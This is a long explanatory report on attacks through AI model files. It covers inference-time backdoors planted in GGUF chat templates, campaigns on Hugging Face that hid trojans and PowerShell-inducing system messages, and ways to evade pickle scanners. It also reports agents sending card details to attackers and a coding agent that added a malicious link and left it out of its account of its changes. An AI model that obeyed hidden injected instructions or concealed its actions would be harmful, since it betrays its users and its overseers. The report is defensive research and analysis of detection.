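Suppose the company with the customer complaints also runs a chatbot whose system instructions call for polite, accurate answers. A customer asks when a product came out and adds "please answer precisely". A normal template marks the instructions, then the question, then the place for the answer. A tampered template can first search the question for that phrase and, if it is there, insert another instruction before the company's own, perhaps to give wrong but believable answers. The model can't distinguish the inserted instruction from one the company wrote.

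The customer sees only the question and the answer. Without the phrase, the tampered template produces the same text as the original, so the company's tests won't detect the tampering unless they happen to include the phrase.

An attacker can also use a template to attack the machine running the model. In 2024, a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, allowed a template to run Python code. The library's developers fixed the flaw by restricting what templates can do. A sandbox can stop a template from reading files or starting programs, but it can't stop a template from adding text to the conversation, because legitimate templates do that too, for example to describe the tools that a model may use.

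*BadTemplate* (2026) stresses that attacks through chat templates take little work, since the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, explain why GGUF files are a likely place for such attacks. Developers usually release full-size weights, which volunteers compress and republish as GGUF files. An attacker can do the same and change the template. Because the developer often hasn't published a GGUF version, users may have no official digest to compare with the file they downloaded.

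### How well the attack works

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or the tampered template and with or without the trigger phrase. With both the tampered template and the phrase, accuracy fell from an average of 89.6% to 14.8%. With only one of them, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers sounded plausible; one model, for example, named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

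Larger models mostly followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Among the Llama models, the smallest still answered 19.2% of the questions correctly and the largest only 0.2%. The Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families showed the same pattern. Qwen3-4B was least affected, with 67.6% correct. Fogel and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions well is easier to misuse in this way, but they say they haven't shown that one causes the other.

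In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They included it in about 90% of answers when told to make it visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment in the page code, and 67% when told to encode it. Without the attack, the address didn't appear. The paper's abstract gives success rates above 80%, which is true of the first two versions but not the third.

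According to the abstract, the results also hold across four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The researchers ran only three of the 18 models on all four, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. The smaller sample matters little, because each engine gives the model the same text after applying the template.

The attack can do more damage when the model is an agent with tools. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The agents carried out the attacker's task in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers don't count Qwen3-8B's low figure as a safety feature, because the model often ran out of space for reasoning before it acted. In other cases where the attack failed, the model kept to the user's task, which looks more like real resistance.

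The usual defences did little to stop the attack. Most are designed to separate trusted instructions from hostile text in web pages or emails, but here the hostile text arrives among the trusted instructions. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also tested two popular agent programs. A shopping agent sent made-up card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase as usual. In five trials, the coding agent OpenHands received the request "make it production ready" and added a link to the researchers' script to the web page it was building. It didn't mention the link when it explained its changes. The trials were few and the researchers chose the settings, so the results show that such attacks are possible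 but not how often they would succeed elsewhere.

### Is it a vulnerability?

Fogel and colleagues uploaded tampered GGUF models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scan of one, a version of Phi-4, raised no warning. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the problem was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

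Both replies are consistent with how the companies treat other reports. Hugging Face fixed the loader flaws because its libraries had run code despite a promise that they would not. Nobody has promised that a template will add only harmless text, and in this attack every program works as intended. But hardly anyone reviews templates when the job is left to users, because few users know that a template is a program, and fewer still could find one inside a GGUF file and judge it.

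Fogel and colleagues offer a tool that compares a downloaded template with the original developer's. It would reveal a simple change, but it would also flag the many templates that people have changed for good reasons. They propose that hubs scan for templates that check the user's message for a phrase and then add an instruction, though an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the change.

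Hubs might also be able to review templates by hand. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 different templates. Reviewers could read all of these and then check only new ones.

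## How many malicious models have been found on public hubs, and how do they reach users?

Düzgün checked chat templates across all of Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models. Other researchers have reported from 14 to roughly 100 there, and one company that scans the site has flagged 51,700. The counts differ so widely mainly because they are based on different files and different definitions of "malicious".

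### What each count covered

In early 2024, the security firm JFrog reported roughly 100 malicious models, a figure that has been widely quoted. One of them, baller423/goober2, opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) took the 4,023 most downloaded of the 555,755 repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. They recorded what 12,973 model files from these repositories made a computer do. The recordings flagged 86 files, which the researchers checked by hand, judging 14 to be malicious. Nine of these opened a reverse shell, three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one displayed the word "pwnd!". The other 72 files had only made the computer open a connection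 to itself.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study, covering 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. The team worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. Their tool extracts code from model files and loader scripts and traces what it does with data, for example whether it sends system information to an outside server. They found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious loader scripts, one of which stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Only 6,578 of the datasets had a loader script, so about 1 script in 730 was malicious, compared with 1 model in 7,800.

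Ten of the 91 models came from a single account, star23. They opened reverse shells to servers in several countries, using code almost identical to what Casey and colleagues found in their nine models. The two teams may well have counted some of the same files, so adding their totals could count those files twice.

The newest academic count is by Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They loaded and ran each model on an isolated machine and counted it as malicious only if it did something harmful. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, they found 41 malicious ones, only two of which they class as real malware. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs. When they continued on Hugging Face until 19 August, they found 105 malicious models among another 224,164, and again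 only two were real malware.

The figure of 51,700 comes from Protect AI, a company that scans files for Hugging Face. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues.

Düzgün's count covers a single day, 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 public repositories held GGUF files. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Düzgün also examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

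| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | models on Hugging Face | models with a harmful program | about 100 |
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 files from the most downloaded repositories | files that took an unwanted action when loaded | 14 files |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models | malicious code, including researchers' demonstrations | 91 models |
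| Protect AI, 2025 | 4.47 million versions of models | anything unsafe or suspicious | 51,700 models |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 new models | harmful behaviour, including researchers' demonstrations | 41 models, 2 of them real malware |
| Düzgün | all public repositories, on one day | GGUF models with a harmful template or hidden program | 5 models |

The count of five therefore doesn't cover the whole hub. Of the 41 models that Ali and Case found, 29 were still online in September, and none of them was a GGUF model. A one-day count also misses anything already removed. For example, two days before the scan, Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories of the campaign that JFrog traced to an AI agent.

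### Test files, unsafe files and false alarms

Many of the models in these counts are researchers' tests. Of the 41 models Ali and Case list, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and one account published nine of those 31. Of the 41, 35 had no downloads when Ali and Case found them.

Bounties probably explain some of these uploads. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that bought Protect AI, offers people rewards for submitting new threats in model files. A researcher who has found a way past a scanner needs an example to prove it, and Hugging Face is an obvious place to upload one. Such a file can still run a stranger's code, so counting it as malicious is reasonable, but it is poor evidence that criminals are attacking users.

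Even the two models that Ali and Case call real malware may be tests. One came from an account called LQCTestingSpace, and the other was called "test-lora-weights". The second collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers, but it had no downloads. It was still online in September, although Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it.

Unsafe files can also be confused with malicious ones. A file is unsafe if its format could carry harmful code, and malicious only if it contains some. Casey and colleagues report that 59% of models used unsafe formats, and that they could insert their own code into 96% of the 10,528 files they tried. These figures are worrying, but they don't show that anyone had attacked the files.

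Scanners that look for risky functions have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, in model files. Hugging Face labels it unsafe because an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function. The researchers checked what the files looked up and found no malicious use. Counting the labels would have produced a total of thousands of problems in the same collection where the researchers found 91 malicious models.

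Unless someone checks scanner warnings by hand, false alarms can greatly inflate the count of malicious models. Ali and Case ran four widely available scanners on 10,000 of the models in their study and got 565 warnings. Only eight of the models were malicious, so the raw count was about 70 times too high. Their own tool had caught five of the eight, which suggests that their total of 41 is somewhat too low.

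Researchers also disagree about how much harm a file must do to count as malicious. Ali and Case tested their tool on the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had used for PickleBall. Twenty-three ran without doing anything that Ali and Case considered harmful, and 16 of those only displayed text. Kellas and colleagues counted a file as malicious if it called a function it had no legitimate reason to call.

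Malicious chat templates are even harder to tell from harmless ones. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that templates can contain system instructions, rules for using tools and the opening words of a reply. All of these have honest uses, so anyone counting malicious templates has to judge the author's intent. The web page *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, nearly five times the total Düzgün found in a smaller collection. Düzgün's report is stronger evidence because it names the models and explains what each one does.

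Companies that sell scanners benefit when the threat looks large. Palo Alto Networks' public database, for instance, labels one small Qwen model "suspicious" and advertises the company's scanner on the same page. Headlines are also generally less reliable than the reports beneath them. Düzgün's tool is free, but the report has "2400+ Victims" in its headline, even though the text explains that the number of downloads is not the number of people.

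The rates are low if one counts only what looks like real malware. Ali and Case found four cases in about 329,000 new models, or roughly one in 82,000. Düzgün found five in 226,310 GGUF repositories, or one in 45,000. But these rates don't measure a user's chance of encountering malware, because people don't pick models at random and attackers work hard to put theirs where people will look.

### The two campaigns that Düzgün found

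The larger campaign came from a new account called Mir2k. According to ThreatRoundup, its owner created 14 repositories on 22 November 2026. Twelve were empty and named after models that people were waiting for, such as "Qwen4-27B". The owner may have been reserving names that users would soon search for.

The other two repositories offered "uncensored" language models, which the attacker uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Each was a GGUF file with a Windows program after its last tensor. A GGUF file starts with tables that give the position of every tensor, and programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only those positions, so extra data at the end doesn't affect the model or cause a warning. The safetensors loader would reject a file with extra data at the end. The attacker compressed the program in one file and put half a megabyte of filler after it in the other. Antivirus programs and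 pickle scanners raised no alert for either file.

At first, both models had harmless chat templates, and the hidden program couldn't start by itself. On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a system message, in French, that told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language of Windows. If the user ran that line, it found the model file on the disk, copied the program out of it and started it. The first version looked for the file in one fixed download folder, and the second searched all of the user's folders, perhaps because the first had often failed to find it.

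The program, named ollie, gives the attacker remote control of the computer. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it steals passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, except those protected by Chrome's newest encryption. It also looks for two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, records what the user types and can watch through the webcam. It mines the cryptocurrency Monero while the computer is idle. The program restarts every ten minutes, and Windows crashes if the user tries to end it.

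The two Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, but that total includes copies downloaded before the attacker switched on the malicious templates. Users with those copies have the hidden program but not the template that activates it, unless they download the model again. The dangerous version was available only from 26 November until Hugging Face disabled the repositories, which it had done by 28 November. A user who had pinned the original commit would have kept the harmless template, but the file would still have contained the hidden program.

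The second account, timdedid, targeted people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer. On 21 and 22 November, it published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised for security work. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download a script from a website the attacker had apparently broken into, and to run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so nobody has described what it did.

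The trigger is so common that almost any user would have set it off, but the attack still needed an agent with permission to use PowerShell and a model that followed the instruction. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and in Fogel and colleagues' tests of template attacks, smaller models often followed instructions less reliably than larger ones. Choosing a small model may therefore have made the attack less effective.

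The three copies had 482 downloads by 27 November, which brings the total for both campaigns to 2,428. Faisal reports 2,807 a day later. Disabling the repositories didn't remove every copy, because timdedid had also put the model on Ollama, a separate hub for local models. On 29 November, KIberblick found it still available there, with 173 downloads and a digest that matched the harmful file's.

### How attackers draw people in

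All five models were labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safety limits. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These labels help attackers attract users because the original developer rarely offers an uncensored version, so people who want one expect to get it from a stranger.

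Other attackers pretend to be a well-known developer. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's description page was a nearly exact copy of OpenAI's, with a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run one of two scripts.

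The Python script displayed made-up training results to look like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts, and took screenshots. On other systems it failed silently. The user started the script by hand, so the attack did not rely on a flaw in a file format or loading library.

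In less than 18 hours, the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, either a first and last name with digits or an adjective and a noun with digits. HiddenLayer offers no comparable evidence about the downloads, but 244,000 in 18 hours is nearly four every second, which is hard to believe for an unknown account. Whoever inflated the numbers wanted people to trust the model because it looked popular.

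Some of the accounts that liked the repository also followed an account called anthfu, which had published six repositories on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Their names borrowed from popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and their loader fetched its commands from the same address. HiddenLayer also found that one of the attacker's servers had distributed a program tied to a fake package on npm, the JavaScript package index. The same people may therefore be attacking both model hubs and package indexes.

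Attackers have disguised several malicious models as Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The LQCTestingSpace model was presented as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained only a reverse shell. It was online for three days in March 2026 and had 108 downloads. By then, every scanner on Hugging Face had either found no issue or not yet finished, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). In October 2026, Pluto Security reported other Qwen2 imitations that mined cryptocurrency.

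An attacker can also take over a name that people already use. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. Suppose a firm called Acme publishes a model as `acme/sorter` and later deletes its account. Other people's setup scripts may still refer to `acme/sorter`. If a stranger registers the name `acme` and creates a model called `sorter`, those scripts will download the stranger's files, and the scripts' owners may not notice.

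*Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes how a stranger can take over an abandoned account name and supply files to scripts that fetch models by that name. The problem can also arise when an owner transfers a model to a different account. Unit 42 reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face because cloud providers' model catalogues can also fetch models by name. Zhao and colleagues had already listed the takeover of abandoned names as a danger in 2024. Pinning a specific commit protects against it, because either the new repository lacks that commit and the download fails, or the stranger has copied the old history and the script gets the original files.

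### Downloads and victims

Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and many downloads don't lead to anyone opening the model. Ant Group's copy of the hub included all 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found, whether or not any employee wanted them. In a later scan, Ali and Case detected a malicious model called antarge/minilm-finetuned within an hour of its upload, and it already had 126 downloads. It seems unlikely that 126 people had chosen an unknown model by then, so automatic systems that copy or check new uploads probably account for most of the downloads.

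Download counts can also understate the number of affected users. Düzgün writes that this number can't exceed the number of downloads, but one person can download a model and put it on a server that a whole company uses. The 2,428 figure leaves out downloads of the copy on Ollama.

In most of these attacks, the victim also had to do something after the download. Mir2k's users had to run a strange command shown at the top of every answer. The fake OpenAI repository harmed only people who started its script on Windows. But a malicious pickle can do harm as soon as a program loads it without restrictions, so it can harm a larger share of the people who download it.

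Published reports identify very few confirmed victims. According to KIberblick, nobody knows how many computers ollie infected. HiddenLayer tells anyone who ran the fake OpenAI loader to wipe the computer and change every password, but it doesn't identify anyone who ran it. In the campaign JFrog reported, the only known victim was the attacker's own agent.

The low number of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that few people have been harmed. A program that steals passwords may leave few traces, and a person whose accounts are broken into weeks later has little reason to suspect a language model. Companies that trace a theft to a model don't always make it public.

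## How well do scanners detect malicious model files?

Hugging Face and several security companies check uploaded models with scanners, which are programs that search files for harmful code. Scanners detect most attacks that reuse well-known methods, but they are much worse at detecting files designed to evade them. Most of their warnings are about harmless models.

### How a scanner reads a file

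Most scanners never load the model. They read a pickle file's instructions without executing them and check every function the file references against a list. A scanner with a denylist flags files that reference functions known to be dangerous, while one with an allowlist flags files that reference any function not known to be harmless.

A denylist scanner flags only the functions its makers have listed as dangerous, so gaps in the list let attacks through. An allowlist scanner flags every function its makers haven't listed as harmless, so gaps cause false alarms instead. For example, if neither list included `print`, the denylist scanner would pass a file that prints "hello" when opened, and the allowlist scanner would flag it.

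Researchers mostly test three open-source scanners. Picklescan reads pickle files and uses a denylist. Hugging Face had a similar tool but decided to contribute to picklescan instead, and the version on its site combines a denylist with an allowlist. Protect AI's ModelScan uses a denylist and also reads some Keras and TensorFlow files. Fickling uses an allowlist and comes from Trail of Bits, the firm that audited safetensors.

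Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how the firm built an allowlist of functions that model files may use, based on 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. A function qualified only if it couldn't run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further functions or open another pickle. In the firm's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The firm had made the malicious files by adding harmful code to clean ones.

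### What Hugging Face does with the results

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a repository at each commit. The site now shows results from five scanners. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for known malware, and Cisco provides this scanning for every public file. ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, so the site also runs its version of picklescan, which lists the functions a file refers to and highlights suspicious ones.

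The other three scanners come from outside companies. Protect AI's Guardian covers pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog's scanner extracts any code it finds in a model and examines how that code uses suspicious functions. VirusTotal, the newest of the three, runs files through dozens of antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would appear on the site.

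If a scanner finds a file unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. The warning doesn't take the file offline, which is why the flagged "test-lora-weights" was still available in September 2026. Hugging Face does remove or disable malicious repositories, often within a day of a report. Companies can block flagged models automatically by putting a filter between their machines and the hub, and JFrog sells one.

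*DITTO* reports how often these labels appeared on pickle files in popular new repositories. Of 8,859 files with a scan result, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Users had to judge the "caution" files, about a third of the total, for themselves. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, including one from IBM with 2.6 million downloads a month. Hugging Face says that a file without a label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

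### Why lists miss harmful files

Python's libraries contain tens of thousands of functions, and some call a dangerous function internally. A denylist may include the inner function but not the outer one, even though only the outer one appears in the model file. Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in libraries and three others common in AI work, and found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Of these, 129 could do harm directly, for example by running commands or reading private files, and four helped an attacker reach other functions.

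Liu and colleagues tried all 133 functions on picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of picklescan and Protect AI's online scanner. Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89%, and the other three missed all or nearly all. The results show that the scanners' denylists were far from complete, but they don't measure how much real malware gets through, because the researchers had deliberately looked for functions outside those lists.

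A scanner can also fail by reading a file differently from the program that loads it. On 20 January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face, whose scanners hadn't marked them unsafe. Each contained a reverse shell near the start of a pickle file that was damaged further on. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so the damage stopped the scan. Python doesn't check the whole file first, so it would have started the reverse shell before reaching the damage.

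ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files, one intact and one damaged. Picklescan warned about the intact file but reported only an error for the damaged one, and opening either file ran the function inside. The two malicious models also came in a type of archive that `torch.load` doesn't open by default, which probably helped them avoid detection but made them harder to use in an attack. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a real attack. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours and changed picklescan to find threats in damaged files.

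Liu and colleagues searched for such mismatches systematically. In five common libraries, they found 22 routes by which loading a model can lead to a pickle, for instance when one archive sits inside another. They tested each route with a plainly dangerous function, so any miss meant the scanner hadn't read the pickle properly. All four scanners missed the function on 19 of the 22 routes. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that still loaded, seven of which worked against all four.

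Software makers have closed only some of these gaps. Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after the researchers' reports and paid them $6,000. The Keras developers closed one route in version 3.9.0. Nvidia closed one route in NeMo, its toolkit for building AI models, but put off a decision on another for a year because it couldn't fix it without making the software unusable. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, regarded the route in their software as an intended feature. Scanners therefore have to cover routes that the makers of the loading software have chosen to leave open.

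### ShadowPickle: harmful code outside the model file

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested three attacks in which some of the harmful code lies outside the model file. All three require the victim to install a Python package or download an extra Python file, which some legitimate repositories also ask users to do. In the first, the model misuses a legitimate package that can run commands. In the second, it uses a harmful file supplied with the model. In the third, the attacker's package replaces a standard part of Python, so a name on the allowlists no longer refers to the code that the lists' makers checked.

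The researchers added each attack to 1,000 popular models, producing 3,000 malicious files, and collected 3,000 clean models for comparison. They tested three ordinary scanners, as well as PyTorch's restricted loading mode and ModelTracer, a tool by Casey and colleagues that loads a model and monitors its behavior.

| Tool | Honest package misused (caught of 1,000) | Extra file (caught of 1,000) | Part of Python replaced (caught of 1,000) | Clean models flagged (of 3,000) |
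|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The paper's main figure, a 63% evasion rate for the third attack, is an average over these five tools. It is a poor guide to any one of them, because two caught nothing and Fickling flagged almost every file, clean or not. The restricted mode did well against the first two attacks, but an attacker using either would tell the victim to turn it off. It stopped 39 attacks of the third kind for an unrelated reason, and it stopped none after a small change to the attack.

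Pradhan and colleagues probably understate how often picklescan and ModelScan flag clean models, because they left out any model that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged, and those scanners include versions of both tools. In *DITTO*, picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%), but that sample is biased towards false positives because it consists of files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had labelled unsafe.

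Fickling's 2,834 false alarms are hard to reconcile with the 1% rate that Trail of Bits reported, but the two teams seem to have tested different parts of the program. Trail of Bits measured its new allowlist for models, while Pradhan and colleagues ran a general safety analysis that also examines how a file uses its data. When they added PyTorch's permitted functions to Fickling's list, it still flagged 2,374 clean models, nearly all because of the check on data use. The number of false alarms a user sees will therefore depend heavily on which part they turn on.

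Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's version of picklescan marked the first two attacks as suspicious but missed the third, and the other four scanners missed all three. The scanner on OpenCSG, another hub, never examined the files, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models.

An attacker who can get someone to install a harmful package doesn't need a model, because the package can run code itself. This is a fair objection for the third attack, where the model mainly helps to hide what happens, but it applies less to the first, where the package is legitimate and checking it would reveal nothing wrong.

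The third attack also has a fairly simple remedy. Pradhan and colleagues wrote a patch, not part of a PyTorch release, that makes PyTorch's restricted mode check that standard parts of Python come from Python's own folders. With the patch, restricted mode stopped all 3,000 malicious files and still flagged only 54 clean ones.

### What scanning still achieves

Defenders can reply that few attackers go to this much trouble. Pradhan and colleagues also tested 85 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues had found on Hugging Face, and picklescan and ModelScan each caught 84. Most of those files used functions that every denylist includes. Kellas and colleagues criticise scanners for missing attacks but agree that scanners are useful against easily recognised malicious content. Attackers will therefore probably need new methods, rather than copied code, to get past scanners.

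A new way to evade scanners may not work for long. After researchers showed that an attacker could hide one pickle inside another, picklescan's developers updated the scanner, and it caught all five examples in the 2026 tests. But updates can be slow. Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 malicious files based on the functions that Liu and colleagues had published the year before. A newer version of picklescan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, while Fickling and PyTorch's restricted mode stopped all 57.

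New attacks are also getting easier to find. Liu and colleagues used a language model to turn candidate functions into attacks, and 104 of the 108 that passed automatic checks worked when the researchers tried them. Ali and Case point out that an attacker can test a file against public scanners before uploading it. Of the 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, ModelScan detected 29%, picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Many of the 41 were researchers' attempts to get past scanners, so detection rates would probably be higher for ordinary malware. Scanning makes an attack harder, but not by much for someone with the skill and patience to test a file first.

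### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Düzgün counted 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, five of them malicious. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 clean repositories would also raise about 226 false alarms. Only five of its roughly 231 alarms, or about 2%, would be real.

The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

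| Clean repositories wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 1,000 | 1,584 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 226 | 2% |
| 1 in 45,000 | 5 | 50% |

Real scanners give similar results. JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe because of a pickle scan and judged more than 96% of the labels to be false alarms. JFrog benefits from a high figure because it sells a scanner that it says removes such alarms, but independent researchers found much the same. Nearly all the warnings in Ali and Case's test of four scanners were false, and *DITTO* treats all 21 of the "unsafe" files in its sample as harmless.

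An alarm is still informative. In the example, the chance that a repository is malicious rises from 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 46 once the scanner flags it. The developer who wants to sort customer complaints can easily avoid a flagged model because many similar ones are available. The hub's staff could feasibly check every alarm, since 231 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about 39 hours.

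Without such checks, users and model owners have to do the work themselves. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model that rates the severity of software flaws asked how to challenge an "unsafe" label that they were fairly sure was wrong. The reply referred them to a general documentation page and an email address. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. Liu and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly see false warnings may stop reading them and would then miss a real one.

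### Following the instructions or running the model

Better scanners check how a file uses a function as well as the function's name. *DITTO* is also the name of a scanner that imitates Python's pickle interpreter. It tracks the values on the stack without calling any dangerous function, then analyses how the file uses each function named in it. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its developers assembled the test files themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so results on other files may be worse. Even at 0.7%, the example above would produce 1,584 false alarms (first row of the table).

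Ali and Case run the model instead. Their tool, ModelShield, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or make a network connection. Thousands of such requests are normal when a model loads, so the tool identifies the ones that came from the model and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It detected all 29 published evasion methods tested, and none of the ordinary scanners did. It raised no false alarms on the models used to test PickleBall.

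ModelShield, which runs each model it checks, took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and more than 35.5 seconds for a tenth of them. At the median speed, one machine would need about 466 days to scan the 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face, and a hundred machines would need just under five days. The true time would be longer because some models take much longer than the median. Scanning only new uploads seems feasible for a large hub.

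ModelShield monitors only what happens during the test. Harmful code can evade it by waiting for a certain date or input, or by doing nothing when it detects a test machine. Pradhan and colleagues tried four ways of disguising their attacks, and detecting the test machine was the most effective. Reading the file can reveal code that never runs in the test, so Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

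### What a scan of the file can't show

A scan covers a file as it was when scanned, but a model can fetch more code later. JFrog describes a model on Hugging Face, zpbrent/transfo-xl, that scanners had marked safe. When a user loaded it, it downloaded a second model, which contained the harmful code. A scanner that checks each file separately can flag the second model as dangerous without connecting it to the first.

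Scanners also can't detect harmful behaviour trained into the weights, as in the complaint sorter that files every complaint about one product under "praise". ModelShield can't detect it by running the model either, because a wrong answer causes no suspicious request to the operating system.

A test set with enough complaints about that product would reveal the problem, but an attacker can make it much harder to find by training the model to misbehave only when a message contains a certain phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years.

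## How has malicious code got into libraries that AI developers trust?

Most malicious packages on PyPI are new, and many have names that people might type by mistake. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) distinguishes these from attacks on widely used packages, in which people who request the software by its correct name receive an attacker's code with it. This has happened to users of three important AI libraries: PyTorch in 2022, Ultralytics in 2024 and LiteLLM in 2026.

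### PyTorch: a public package with a private name

PyTorch's developers regularly release test versions known as nightly builds. In 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own package index. The name was still free on PyPI, so a stranger uploaded a different package there under the same name.

When someone installed a PyTorch nightly build, pip, Python's standard installer, could find torchtriton in two places. PyTorch explained that the copy on PyPI took precedence, so pip fetched the attacker's version. This kind of attack, known as dependency confusion, didn't require the attacker to break into PyTorch's systems or steal a password.

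The false package was available from 25 to 30 December 2022. It contained a program that collected the user's name, the computer's name, the environment variables and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It also took the contents of the folder where developers keep SSH keys, which let them log in to other machines. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, but keys and settings files are much smaller. The program sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS queries to turn a website's name into an address, and company networks rarely block them.

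The program ran only when the user's code loaded Triton, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some people who installed the package lost nothing. Users of PyTorch's stable releases never received the package.

PyTorch's developers learned of the malicious package on the afternoon of 30 December. They withdrew the affected nightly builds, switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

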